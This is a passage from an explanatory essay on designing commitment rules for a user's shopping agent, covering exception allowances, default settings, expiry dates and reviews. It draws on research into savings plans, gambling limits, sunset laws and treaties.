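These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies asked people at different times. Savers chose a lock before any temptation arose, as Dana does at noon. Viewers rated the app just after watching, when they were more like Dana at 11 p.m. Viewers also had good reasons to leave Focus, because many searched for one video, watched it and then looked for related ones. Dana regrets three quarters of the purchases her rule blocks, so an exit she could use freely would suit her much less.

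The outcomes also differ. Deposits show which account people choose, but not whether it leaves them better off, and a rating of a video session doesn't show whether a commitment lasted. Lukoff and colleagues think Switch worked because people could start without seeing anything distracting. Dana can have the agent hold shops' sale emails until morning, which applies the same feature without loosening her rule.

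### How large a charge should be

The present-bias formula gives a charge that would, in principle, make Dana choose at night as she would at noon. Suppose a purchase brings enjoyment E now and a loss L next week. At 11 p.m. it is worth E − βL to her. An immediate charge of (1 − β) × L brings this down to E − L, which has the same sign as her judgement at noon:

E − βL − (1 − β)L = E − L

Her β is 0.6 and the loss in the original example was 15, so the charge is 6. The impulse purchase, with enjoyment of 10, was worth +1 to her at night and is now worth −5. A purchase with enjoyment of 20 is worth +5 even after the charge, so she makes it.

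In practice, neither Dana nor the agent knows L for each purchase, and users may set the charge too low. Beshears and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which savers chose their own penalty for failing to follow their savings plan, and more than half paid it. A charge also makes Dana's good purchases more expensive.

If the purchase can be delayed, a waiting period has neither drawback, because it moves the enjoyment into the future, where β discounts it too. Dana's agent already holds doubtful orders until 7 a.m. For an order that can't wait that long, such as the flowers, she could require a 20-minute wait between asking for an exception and using it. The 20 minutes is a guess, because nobody knows how far ahead she still treats as "now".

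### What two exceptions a month would do

Suppose Dana attempts her usual eight purchases a month, two of which are justified, and allows herself two exceptions without having to explain them. On the earlier figures, a £100 purchase she regrets costs her £20. Missing a justified purchase costs her £20 if it is ordinary or £150 if it is urgent. The table shows her average monthly loss.

| Arrangement | Good purchases missed | Regretted purchases made | Loss if the good ones are ordinary | Loss if they are urgent |
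|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 6 | £120 | £120 |
| Rule without exceptions | 2 | 0 | £40 | £300 |
| Two exceptions, used well | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| Two exceptions, used at random | 1.5 | 1.5 | £60 | £255 |
| Two exceptions, used on her first two impulses | 2 | 2 | £80 | £340 |

Random use means she picks two of the eight at random. Using the exceptions on the first two things she wants each month gives the same average, as long as good purchases are as likely to come early as late. The last row assumes she uses both exceptions on purchases she will regret.

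If Dana uses her allowance at random, it lets through a quarter of what the strict rule would block. The result is then a quarter of the way from the strict rule to no rule, so one of those two must be at least as good. The allowance is justified only if she picks exceptions better than chance would, or if having it makes her keep the rule for longer.

An exception used on a good purchase saves her g, the harm of missing it, and one used on a bad purchase costs her r, the harm of regretting it. The allowance therefore reduces her losses if the share she uses well is greater than

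r / (r + g)

For ordinary purchases, she has to use one of the two exceptions well just to match the strict rule. If she used them at random, she would use only a quarter of them well on average. For urgent purchases the required share is two in seventeen, as it was for unchecked claims, but urgent needs should mostly have their own clauses.

If an allowance led Dana to keep her rule for longer, that could make up for some badly chosen exceptions. Compared with no rule, the strict rule saves her £80 a month when her good purchases are ordinary. The rule saves £60 with an allowance used at random and £40 with one used on impulses. If frustration made her delete the strict rule after six months, it would save £480. The rule with an allowance would save as much if she kept it for eight months with random use, or twelve with impulsive use. The step study makes some gain in persistence plausible,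 but nobody has measured how long people keep a rule like hers.

Limiting exceptions should also help her choose when to use one. The impulse purchase is worth +1 to her at 11 p.m. Saving the exception for a later purchase that month, with enjoyment of 20 and a loss of 15, is worth 0.6 × (20 − 15) = 3 to her tonight if she is certain to need it. She will therefore save the exception if she thinks the chance of needing it is more than one in three. A stronger temptation, with enjoyment of 14, would be worth +5 tonight, so she would use the exception even if she were certain to need it later. On the last night of the month, she has almost no reason to save an unused exception.

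### Resets and carry-over

Shorter periods appear safer. *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves*, an earlier report of the step study by Sharif and Shu, found that weekly skips helped people at every level of self-control, while the pool of eight skips beat the plain seven-day goal only among people who scored higher on a self-control questionnaire. The statistical evidence for that difference was borderline, but it favours giving Dana one exception on the 1st of the month and another on the 16th, so that she can't use both in the first week.

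The allowance should reset at noon. Her rule runs through midnight, so with a midnight reset she could use one exception at 11:50 p.m. and the next at 12:10 a.m.

Splitting the month means that both of her good purchases may fall in the same half. If each is equally likely to fall in either half, this happens in about half of months, and she misses one good purchase each time, an average loss of £10 a month. Letting an unused exception carry over recovers part of that loss and removes the reason to waste it on the 15th. Unlimited carry-over would let her save up a dozen exceptions over a quiet half-year and use them all in the November sales, so a sensible limit is two exceptions at any time.

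The weekly skips in the step study did not carry over, yet people who had them hit the target on all seven days more often than people with the five-day goal. Evidently they didn't use skips just because the skips were about to expire. But a new coat is more tempting than a missed walk, so Dana has more reason than they did to use an exception before it expires. She should not be able to borrow exceptions from the next period for ordinary purchases, because she misjudges trades that offer pleasure now and a loss later.

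### An emergency after the last exception

Before the agent deducts an exception from Dana's allowance, it should check whether one of her clauses already covers the purchase. If one does, as when her train is cancelled, the purchase should not reduce the allowance. All of the clauses should still apply after the allowance runs out.

Some emergencies won't fall under any clause. Suppose Dana used her last exception on the 18th. At 11:30 p.m. on the 20th, a man follows her from the station and she wants a £55 taxi home. The trains are running, so the train clause doesn't apply. The agent can't verify that she is being followed, but it can see what she is buying. At setup, she should therefore list a few kinds of purchase that she can still make after her exceptions run out, such as a ride home, a room for the night, medicine or a locksmith, each with a price limit.

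A false claim of this kind does little harm, since few people take taxis for fun. To discourage casual use, each claim can cancel the next exception due. If that exception is no longer available, the agent should still book the taxi.

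## Defaults for what the user leaves blank

Dana's setting now has fields for a price limit, blocked hours, a reason, several clauses, an allowance and a list of emergency purchases. She probably won't fill them all in. The agent still has to allow or refuse an order for £48 plus £6 delivery, so any missing answer it needs will be filled in somehow. If the developer hasn't chosen a default, the model makes one up when the order comes in. A missing expiry date usually means the rule never ends, even if nobody intended that.

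### Four ways to fill a blank

The developer can use the term most users would choose, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. This works for deciding whether a £50 limit includes delivery charges, because most people who set that limit care about what leaves their account.

Another option is to fill the blank with the term that does the least harm if it is wrong. Suppose a train clause doesn't say what to do when the rail company's service is down, and four in five users would want the agent to refuse a taxi. Allowing the taxi would cost each of those four £5, while refusing it would cost the fifth £150. The average cost per user is therefore £30 for refusing and £4 for allowing, so the agent should allow the taxi even though most users would want it refused.

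The agent can also infer the missing term from the user's other answers. Dana has said she would accept missing any sale, so the agent can refuse flash sales without asking her. It should infer only from what she said or chose while rested, or the rule will end up following her midnight habits.

Finally, the developer can choose a term that few users want, so that they replace it with their own. This is an information-forcing default.

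### Penalty defaults in contract law

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set out the theory of such defaults, which they called penalty defaults, in a 1989 article on incomplete contracts. They argued that the right term for filling a gap depends on why the gap exists, whereas the usual view was that courts should choose whatever most parties would have wanted. If the parties left the gap to save drafting costs, the majority's term saves everyone effort. But sometimes one party gains by withholding useful information, and a default that suits that party rewards it for doing so.

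Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier could not have foreseen the lost profits and so did not have to pay them.

An invented example shows how this rule can prompt people to reveal information. Parcels arrive late 10% of the time, or 1% if the carrier spends £5 on special handling. A delay costs nine in ten customers £20 and the tenth, a miller, £200.

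1. Special handling saves an ordinary customer £1.80 on average, so it isn't worth £5. It saves the miller £18, so he should have it.
2. Suppose the carrier must pay all losses by default. It can't tell the customers apart, so it adds the average expected loss, £3.80, to every price. If the miller identified himself, he would pay £7: £5 for handling and £2 for the remaining risk. He therefore says nothing, and his parcel gets no special handling.
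3. Suppose instead that the default caps compensation at £20. A silent miller pays £2 for that cover and bears another £18 of expected loss himself. Identifying himself still costs £7, so he speaks up and saves £13.

The third step works only if the miller knows about the cap when he hands over the parcel. If he doesn't, he stays silent and the carrier learns nothing. When the parcel is late, the miller loses £180 for not having noticed the default.

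Ayres and Gertner also discussed American sales law, under which a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. A court can look up a market price, but only the parties know how much they meant to trade. Dana's agent can likewise work out what an order costs, but not how much she wants to let herself spend.

Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that the theory treats losses as certain when they vary. A miller is more likely than other customers to suffer a loss as large as the cap, so cover priced for the average customer is a bargain for him, and he gives it up if he identifies himself. Ayres and Gertner accepted this as a further reason to stay silent, but answered that it doesn't show courts should return to the term most parties would want.

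Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denied that the law contains any such rules. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, had defended the theory against an earlier critique by Posner, arguing that even a very simple model is useful if it provides a counterexample to the belief that defaults should always follow the majority.

A developer can write a penalty default and display it on the screen, so it matters little whether courts use them. A greater difficulty is that Dana leaves fields blank because answering takes effort, not because she has a secret to protect, so an unattractive default has to overcome procrastination.

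### Requiring an answer

A form can also require a choice instead of offering a default. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a natural experiment at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan, and only about 5% failed to do so. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing were not enrolled.

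Of the people hired in the first seven months of 1997, 69% had joined within three months, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The 1998 group took 30 months to reach 69%. The deadline doesn't seem to have made the 1997 group careless, because they chose savings rates close to those of similar 1998 hires after 30 months.

The company didn't assign people to the two systems at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive, so the comparison may understate the effect of requiring a choice. The requirement was also mild because people faced no penalty for ignoring the form, although the form came with legally required paperwork and the personnel department chased late replies.

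Their model explains why a worse default can leave people better off. Suppose correcting a default would take Dana effort worth £3, and leaving it costs her £1.50 a month, starting next month. With her β of 0.6, waiting until next month to correct it feels like a cost of 0.6 × (£1.50 + £3) = £2.70, which is less than £3, so she puts it off. If she reasons the same way every month, she loses £18 in a year to avoid £3 of effort. If the default cost her £2.50 a month, waiting would feel like a cost of £3.30, and she would correct it at once. Dana wrongly expects to act next month. The people in the model foresee their own delays, but they too can lose more from a mildly unsuitable default than from a terrible one.

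Carroll and colleagues find that a default in the middle of the range is best when people want similar things and procrastinate little. If people procrastinate little but want different things, a default nearer one end can work better because it pushes those furthest from it to act. When people procrastinate a lot and want different things, the best policy is to require a choice. In the model, this is equivalent to setting a default so bad that everyone replaces it immediately, so a required field is the extreme case of an information-forcing default.

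All this assumes people know what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think employees generally know how much saving suits them, but favour a default for investments, which many people understand poorly. Dana knows which hours cause her trouble but is less likely to know which rail data service is reliable, so the agent should choose the service for her.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

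Even a required question can influence how people answer it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this in 2020 with customers of the gambling company bet365. It invited 45,000 people who had no deposit limit to set one, and 1,731 did. Some chose from the usual menu, which included very high amounts, some chose from a menu of lower amounts, and some typed a figure into an empty box. Every version accepted limits of up to £100,000.

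Converted to daily amounts, the median limit was £14.30 with the usual menu, £8.30 with the lower one and £7.10 with the box. The team estimated that each new version cut limits by about 45%, using a method that reduces the influence of a few very large limits. It found no statistically significant change in how much people deposited over the next 30 days, but so few people set limits that the trial could have missed a sizeable change.

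The Behavioural Insights Team's *Experiments to explore renaming and mandating deposit limit tools* (2021) compared four screens in an online experiment with 2,114 British adults. Participants imagined opening a gambling account and could set a limit of up to £500.

| Screen | Average limit | Changed the default | Chose the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional empty box | £77 | No default | 3% |
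| Required empty box | £88 | No default | 5% |
| £50 default, editable on the screen | £62 | 66% | 2% |
| £50 default, raised only by emailing customer service | £57 | 22% | 1% |

A shorter account by the Behavioural Insights Team gives £80 for the required box, but the order of the results is the same. Two thirds of people changed the default when it was easy to do so, but fewer than a quarter did when they had to send an email. This suggests that over 40% would have kept a figure they didn't prefer. Yet the two groups were equally likely to call the limit "not at all restrictive", so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

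In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), 6,049 people who gambled used a mock banking app. Those who set a limit chose £123 a month on average when the app suggested nothing, and about £91 when it suggested £30. About one in three kept the £30. The team set this figure at 1% of median household income because banks said they would struggle to tailor it to each customer.

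A low suggested limit may protect a gambler, but Dana needs a limit that separates her good purchases from her bad ones, and £20 would block more of both. Her agent should show an empty box, as British gambling companies must now do under the rules described in *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025). Once she has typed a figure, the agent can tell her how many of her past orders that limit would have blocked, so she can use her records without the agent suggesting a number first.

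### Dana's rule, field by field

As with exception clauses, a question is worth asking if the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the effort of answering. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| Field | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Effort of answering | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | 80% | £100 | £80 | £1 | Require an answer |
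| Blocked hours | 50% | £100 | £50 | £1 | Require an answer |
| Reason for the rule | 60% | £40 | £24 | £5 | Ask, but accept a blank |
| Expiry date | 50% | £80 | £40 | £1 | Lapse after 30 days unless she names a date |
| Delivery charges | 20% | £3 | £0.60 | £1 | Count them towards the limit |
| Time zone when abroad | 10% | £8 | £0.80 | £1 | Use local time |
| Emergencies outside every clause | 5% | £10 | £0.50 | £1 | Allow a short list, such as a ride home |

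Giving a reason should be optional. A reason is worth far more than the effort of giving it, but requiring one would produce vague answers like "save money". If Dana leaves it blank, the agent should follow her wording and hold any doubtful order until 7 a.m. The allowance can start at zero because she may use it no better than at random, and she can add one later.

The agent fills the last three fields without asking, but it should still list them on the final screen so that Dana can correct them.

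An expiry date suits an information-forcing default because the rule can start without one, and because a lapsed rule is easy to restore. Thirty days is only a placeholder until the user chooses a term. On the earlier figures, the rule saves Dana £80 a month. On the last day, she compares £1 of effort now with losing that £80 next month, which feels like a loss of 0.6 × £80 = £48, so she should answer. A user who gets almost nothing from the rule will let it lapse and lose little.

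Before the last day, though, Dana loses nothing by waiting, and answering tomorrow feels like only £0.60. The agent therefore has to explain at setup what happens if she doesn't answer, and ask again at noon on day 30. If it waited until 11 p.m., it would be asking her in the moment, when she would be pleased to see the rule go. Without a warning, she wouldn't know the consequence of not answering, like the miller who had never heard of the cap.

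### Failures and how to spot them

**Users often accept defaults and skip explanations.** Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025), in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?*, had 3,500 British adults join a mock social network and choose how much sensitive content to see. When nothing was selected in advance, 24% chose to see less of it, compared with 15% when "all content types" was already selected. People given this default could change their choice with one click after browsing, but they were no more likely to do so than people who had started without a default. When the tutorial was optional, 73% skipped it.

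A low rate of later changes is therefore weak evidence that a default suits people. A better test is to show different defaults to random groups of new users. If each group mostly keeps the default it saw, people are accepting it without thinking. When a field is required, careless answers tend to cluster at the maximum or at a figure that never has any effect. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that only about one in five British gambling accounts has a deposit limit, and that more than a third of those limits are above £50,000. The equivalent for Dana would be a limit higher than any order she has ever placed, so her rule would never refuse anything.

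**Users abandon setup.** The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) reports a trial in which 23,592 bet365 customers were invited to set a deposit limit. On the standard screen, 4.4% set one. Adding an optional question about their reason, with text-message reminders to follow, lowered this to 2.9%. Asking what advice they would give someone else lowered it from 4.4% to 3.6%.

This is a reason for caution about the purpose record, though the trial can't separate the effect of the question from that of the reminders. The customers had also been gambling without a limit until a pop-up interrupted them, whereas Dana went looking for a rule. The agent can reduce the risk by saving a working rule once she has entered the limit and hours, then asking for her reason.

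When users abandon setup, usage data show a drop in completions at one screen. A developer who examined only finished rules could mistake this for success. In the trial, customers who saw the extra questions set lower limits on average, but the team warns that different kinds of people may have completed each version. When users don't notice an expiry default, the data show many rules lapsing on day 30 and the same users setting them up again a few weeks later.

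**Defaults can serve the provider.** A company that earns commission on purchases gains if its agent leaves delivery charges out of the spending limit or allows every doubtful order. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) found that gambling sites often set the default stake and quick-deposit amount above the minimum. Not all defaults favour the provider. *Research into potentially harmful online choice architecture*, a British government study of websites and apps, found that about 64% of defaults pointed to cheaper or similarly priced options.

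An auditor can compare the default with the answers of users who chose for themselves. If most of them count delivery towards the limit and the default doesn't, the provider can't defend the default as what most people want. The default might still be the safer term, so the auditor should also check how often users return the purchases it allows.

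## Choosing an expiry date and what happens then

A 30-day lapse is a stopgap for users who name no date. Dana can choose a better date herself and decide what the agent should do if that date passes and she hasn't answered its question.

If Dana does nothing, a rule with an expiry date ends, but a rule with only a scheduled review continues. This difference mattered in the 1960s negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, American officials expected countries without nuclear weapons to object to a treaty of unlimited duration, and assumed that a review conference after five years would satisfy them. The final text kept the conference but also required members to decide after 25 years how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

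### Four outcomes

If the date arrives and Dana hasn't replied, her rule can end, continue, weaken or pause.

| Outcome | What changes for Dana | Whom it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule ends | She can buy anything at night | A user whose life has changed | She loses a rule she still needs |
| It continues until she ends it | Nothing | A user who still needs the rule but puts off renewing it | An outdated rule keeps refusing good purchases |
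| It continues in a weaker form | A 20-minute wait replaces each refusal | A user who might or might not still need it | The wait may be too short to stop her |
| It pauses until she answers | The agent refuses nothing but keeps the rule, and one reply restores it | A user who can't reply, perhaps because she is in hospital, and needs to buy things at night | She may enjoy the pause and never reply |

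The choice between ending and continuing depends on how likely the rule is to suit her still, and on how soon she would notice a mistake. Let p be the chance that the rule still helps her, B its monthly benefit if it does, and H its monthly harm if it doesn't. Let T₁ be the number of months she takes to notice that a useful rule has lapsed, and T₂ the number she takes to cancel an outdated one. Ending the rule is then the cheaper outcome when

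p × B × T₁ < (1 − p) × H × T₂

On the earlier figures, B is £80. If Dana starts working night shifts, all eight purchases the rule blocks each month may be good ones, so H is 8 × £20 = £160. If she would notice either mistake within a week, the rule should end only if p is below two thirds.

However, a lapse is harder to notice than an outdated rule, which refuses a good order within days. After a lapse, parcels arrive with no sign that the rule has ended. If Dana took three months to notice the lapse and a week to cancel an outdated rule, letting the rule end would do less harm only if p were below one in seven.

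### How long personal rules last

When the US Do Not Call registry opened in June 2003, barring most telemarketers from calling the numbers on it, each registration lasted five years. By December 2007 it had logged more than 144 million numbers, and the first were due to expire the following summer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the registry, planned a campaign to tell people to register again. In a speech published as Vote Smart's *Do-Not-Call Improvement Act of 2007* (2007), the House sponsor of a bill to end expiry warned that many people didn't realise their registration had expired. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's report, *Do-Not-Call Improvement Act of 2007* (2007), likewise gave confusion and unwanted calls as reasons for the change.

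The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *Do-Not-Call Improvement Act of 2007* (2008), bars the FTC from removing a number from the registry because of its age. A number stays until its owner asks to remove it, or until the FTC finds that it is invalid or now belongs to someone else. The registry had 258,515,050 active registrations in September 2025, according to the FTC's *2025 DNC Report to Congress* (2025), but this doesn't show how many people would choose to register again.

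Permanent listings suit the registry because H is close to zero. Someone who no longer minds sales calls loses little by missing them and can leave at any time. The law also shows that an event can be a better way to end a rule than a date. Dana's rule could likewise end when her calendar shows regular night shifts.

Gambling self-exclusion is a harder case, because the consequences can be ruinous if an exclusion lapses when it shouldn't. Carran (2025) reports in *Online Self-Exclusion* that some countries end an exclusion automatically and others require the gambler to take an active step, but regulators don't agree on what that step should be. Some "permanent" exclusions last only five, seven or twelve years.

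Britain requires customers to take an active step if they want to gamble again when their chosen exclusion period ends. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion*, a good-practice code for online operators, says that the shortest exclusion they offer should last six to twelve months. After the chosen period, the exclusion should stay in place for at least seven more years unless the customer asks to gamble again. They must ask by phone or in person, then wait a day. The operator doesn't have to judge whether they are ready, because this contact is only meant to make them consider the decision. For betting shops and other premises, the Commission sets the extra period at six months.

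The GAMSTOP register lets people in Britain exclude themselves from licensed gambling sites for six months, one year or five years. Since December 2024, people can also choose five years with auto-renewal, as GAMSTOP's *Can I self exclude for more than five years* explains. They can switch off the renewal only in the last six months of a term. According to GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy*, the exclusion renews up to four times, for a maximum of 25 years.

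Some American states limit psychiatric advance directives to a few years, and Dutch law requires each self-binding statement to give a period of validity. Crises may be years apart, so a directive with a short term can expire before anyone has used it. It may also expire during a crisis, when the patient can't make a new one. Oregon's statute has dealt with this by keeping a directive in force if clinicians are already using it on its last day, until the patient regains capacity.

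There is little evidence on what people do when a term ends. Carran found very limited evidence on which features of self-exclusion help people. Congress changed the Do Not Call rules before the first registrations ran out, so nobody learned how many people would have renewed. The savings plan described earlier is a rough guide. Far fewer new employees joined promptly when doing nothing kept them out than when the company required an answer. If people treat renewal the same way, many users who do nothing will lose rules they would have kept if the agent had required them to choose.

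### Laws that end on a set date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces the practice in America to the colonial assemblies, many of which had a committee to report on laws due for renewal. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give opponents a chance to warn the public.

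Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because no generation had the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that nobody could say when one generation ended, and that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability. But he had also predicted that, in doubtful cases, legislatures would write laws that needed "renewal instead of repeal".

In the 1970s, reformers applied expiry dates to government agencies. Colorado, Florida and Alabama passed the first general sunset laws in 1976. Eventually 36 states had them, but only 22 still used them by 1992. Gersen attributes the decline to the work that reviews created and to doubts about their benefits.

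Texas has kept its system since 1977. Most agencies there close on a fixed date, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, Sunset Commission staff investigate it, and the commission holds a public hearing. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that after 603 reviews, the legislature had abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 by transferring or merging their functions, or about one for every six reviews.

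The closure rate is higher among agencies that the process can abolish, because some reviews cover bodies that it can't. These made up nine of the twelve reviewed in 2024–25 (Texas Sunset Commission, 2025). But the legislature might have closed some of the 96 anyway. Guido Calabresi, a judge whom Gersen cites, suspected that the rules sunset laws had removed by the early 1980s would have been repealed anyway.

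Reviews change agencies more often than they end them. About 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law. An agency's work can also continue after the agency is abolished. In 2025, legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but they moved the lottery to another department and ordered another review in 2028–29.

Gersen mainly argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, and that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. A permanent law takes most of that effort at the start. A temporary law takes more effort to renew when it expires, but it may need less defending before then, since opponents have little reason to seek repeal in the second year of a three-year law. Dana may similarly be less tempted to delete a rule at midnight if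 it has only two weeks left.

Gersen favours temporary laws when the first decision is likely to be wrong, especially after a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate the danger. Dana wrote her rule soon after returning five parcels in a month, so she may have overreacted too. If the first decision was probably right, an expiry date adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law. Gersen also warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. Dana might likewise accept a poor price limit if the agent presents her rule as only a trial.

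Many temporary laws become permanent in practice. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a subsidy that began as a local answer to a temporary problem, then grew through repeated extensions until it was very hard to repeal. But Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. Kysar (2011) disputes the claim that sunset clauses give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

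In the model of *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the law expired, not on the temporary law's merits. Dana could likewise renew a mediocre rule because the alternative is six regretted purchases a month. Her renewal would show that she prefers the rule to no rule, but not that its limit or hours are right.

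### When a short first term is best

Treaties offer better evidence on how long a first term should be. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) uses a random sample of 234 international agreements, most of which have a planned end. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that over 80% of the economic agreements have one, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

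Her explanation is uncertainty. Governments can't foresee every shock, and they can judge the quality of some agreements only once they are in effect. In the sample, fixed terms are more common where this uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* offers another explanation, that existing laws and institutions significantly influence the choice.

The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a fixed term can make a commitment possible. It set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, because they knew they would negotiate again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement, but the cooperation continued. Once prices had steadied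 and the Cold War was over, the members no longer needed the agreements, so Koremenos counts their end as a success.

People can also improve a commitment's wording from one term to the next. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967. Some products were dropped over time, and the fourth agreement added delivery periods and maximum quantities.

A short term helps only if the parties can learn something before it ends. In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), greater uncertainty about how an agreement will work favours a limited term, but noise, meaning changes in results that the agreement didn't cause, makes one less valuable. For Dana, a month of illness would be noise, because she might shop less at night regardless of her rule.

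Governments give treaties a fixed term partly to settle how they will divide the gains. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who has nobody to bargain with, but the advice to keep the first commitment short when experience will soon show whether its terms are right still does.

### Dana's first term

Three dates can help her choose the term:

- the end of whatever prompted the rule, such as a stressful project;
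- the earliest date by which she can tell whether the rule works;
- the date when her reason is likely to fade, such as the end of an evening course that leaves her tired.

The first term should normally end on the second date. If the prompting event or the reason for the rule will end sooner, she should use that date instead. If it will end later, she can renew the rule until then once she knows it works.

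To estimate the learning time, suppose that the day after each refusal, Dana tells the agent whether she still wants the item. When good purchases are ordinary, missing one costs as much as regretting one, so the rule is worth having if she would have regretted more than half of the purchases it blocks. Her history suggests three quarters. The agent needs enough refusals to distinguish three quarters from a half. With n refusals, chance usually moves the observed share by no more than

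2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

This equals one quarter when n is 12. If the true share is three quarters, Dana would expect to regret about nine of the twelve, and usually between six and twelve. She makes eight forbidden attempts a month, so reaching twelve takes about six weeks. With a rule that she triggers twice a year, it would take six years, so she would learn almost nothing from a short term.

If Dana sets her rule on 3 November, a six-week term would end in the middle of her Christmas shopping. Buying presents would make her spending harder to interpret, and a lapse then would be expensive. Her tiredness at night has no obvious end date, so she extends the first term to noon on 16 January.

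If she doesn't answer by then, the rule should end, because at setup she can't be confident that an untested rule will suit her. If p is one half and the rule is outdated because it lacks a change she didn't foresee, a week under an unneeded rule costs £40 and a week without a needed one costs £20. The agent must tell her promptly when the rule lapses, because ending it by default has no advantage if she takes twice as long to notice a lapse as to cancel a bad rule.

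Once the rule has been shown to work, p rises above two thirds and the rule should continue if she doesn't respond. If she still prefers it to lapse by default, later terms should be long. Suppose each renewal takes her £1 of effort, she misses one in ten, and a missed renewal leaves her without the rule for a month, a loss of £80. Each renewal then costs £1 + 0.1 × £80 = £9 on average, or £108 a year for monthly terms and £18 for six-month terms.

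### What can go wrong at the end of a term

A rule can expire at a moment of temptation. If Dana's setting gave only a date, the software might end the rule at midnight, two hours into her blocked hours. The agent should end it at noon and avoid dates just before a sale. Shops may also be advertising that week, so for a few days after the rule lapses, the agent should keep holding their emails until morning. Britain's Gambling Commission similarly expects gambling companies to send no marketing to people whose exclusion has expired until those people decide to return. It may take action against a company or its managers if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent such marketing.

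Users can also wait for a rule to expire. Present bias alone wouldn't make Dana plan this, because on Thursday night, buying the headphones on Saturday looks as unattractive to her as it does at noon. She might still buy them when Saturday came. If she has wanted something every day for a fortnight, including at noon, it may be a good purchase that the rule should never have blocked.

A lasting craving is more dangerous. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion in social responsibility* describes six months as the time people generally need to deal with problem gambling, but somebody could spend those months looking forward to the last day. In Britain, they would still have to phone and wait a day before regaining access. People can also add a longer period at any time, without waiting for the last day, according to GAMSTOP's *How do I add another exclusion*. Dana's agent could let her renew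 her rule at any time during the day. If she lets the rule lapse, the agent could keep blocking anything it refused in the final week for another seven nights, while letting her buy it by day.

A rule may lapse without anyone intending it. In 2009 the Texas legislature ended its session without renewing several agencies, including the transportation department, and the governor had to call a special session. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind down, so such a mistake doesn't close it immediately. Dana's agent should ask her about renewing the rule more than once before it expires, on a timetable she sets along with her reviews. If the rule lapses, the agent should tell her at noon the next day and keep the rule saved for a few months so she can restore it with one reply.

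The opposite failure is renewing a rule without thinking, which is easy when renewal takes one button press or happens by default. Dana can limit this by allowing two automatic renewals of six months each, after which the rule ends unless she answers. When she does answer, the agent should offer to renew the rule with changes as well as to keep or end it, so that she isn't choosing only between a mediocre rule and no rule. Hamilton relied on an opposition to challenge each renewal of the army's funding. The only opposition to Dana's rule is Dana herself in the moment, so the agent should also show her the saved arguments she made at night.

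## Reviewing the rule and changing it between reviews

If Dana renews her rule for six months in January and the £50 limit becomes too strict in February, the agent will keep refusing good orders until July unless she reviews the rule sooner. If the agent asked her to review it more often, she could correct the limit earlier, but she would also have more chances to drop a rule she still needs.

### What people choose when software keeps asking

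HabitLab is a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on websites such as Facebook or YouTube. When a user opens one of these sites, HabitLab can show an intervention. An easy one displays a timer, a medium one hides the news feed until the user asks for it, and a hard one closes the page when a countdown ends. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein studied how users' choices among these difficulty levels changed over time in *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021). The users had found the extension themselves and were not paid.

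The harder interventions saved more time. The median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

When they installed HabitLab, 8,372 people chose a level of intervention. Most wanted some intervention, and "no intervention" was the least popular answer. The extension then prompted them to choose again as they visited the sites they had selected. Of the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times, 73% chose no intervention on the 200th occasion, although they still had the extension installed. This figure leaves out everyone who uninstalled it before answering 200 times.

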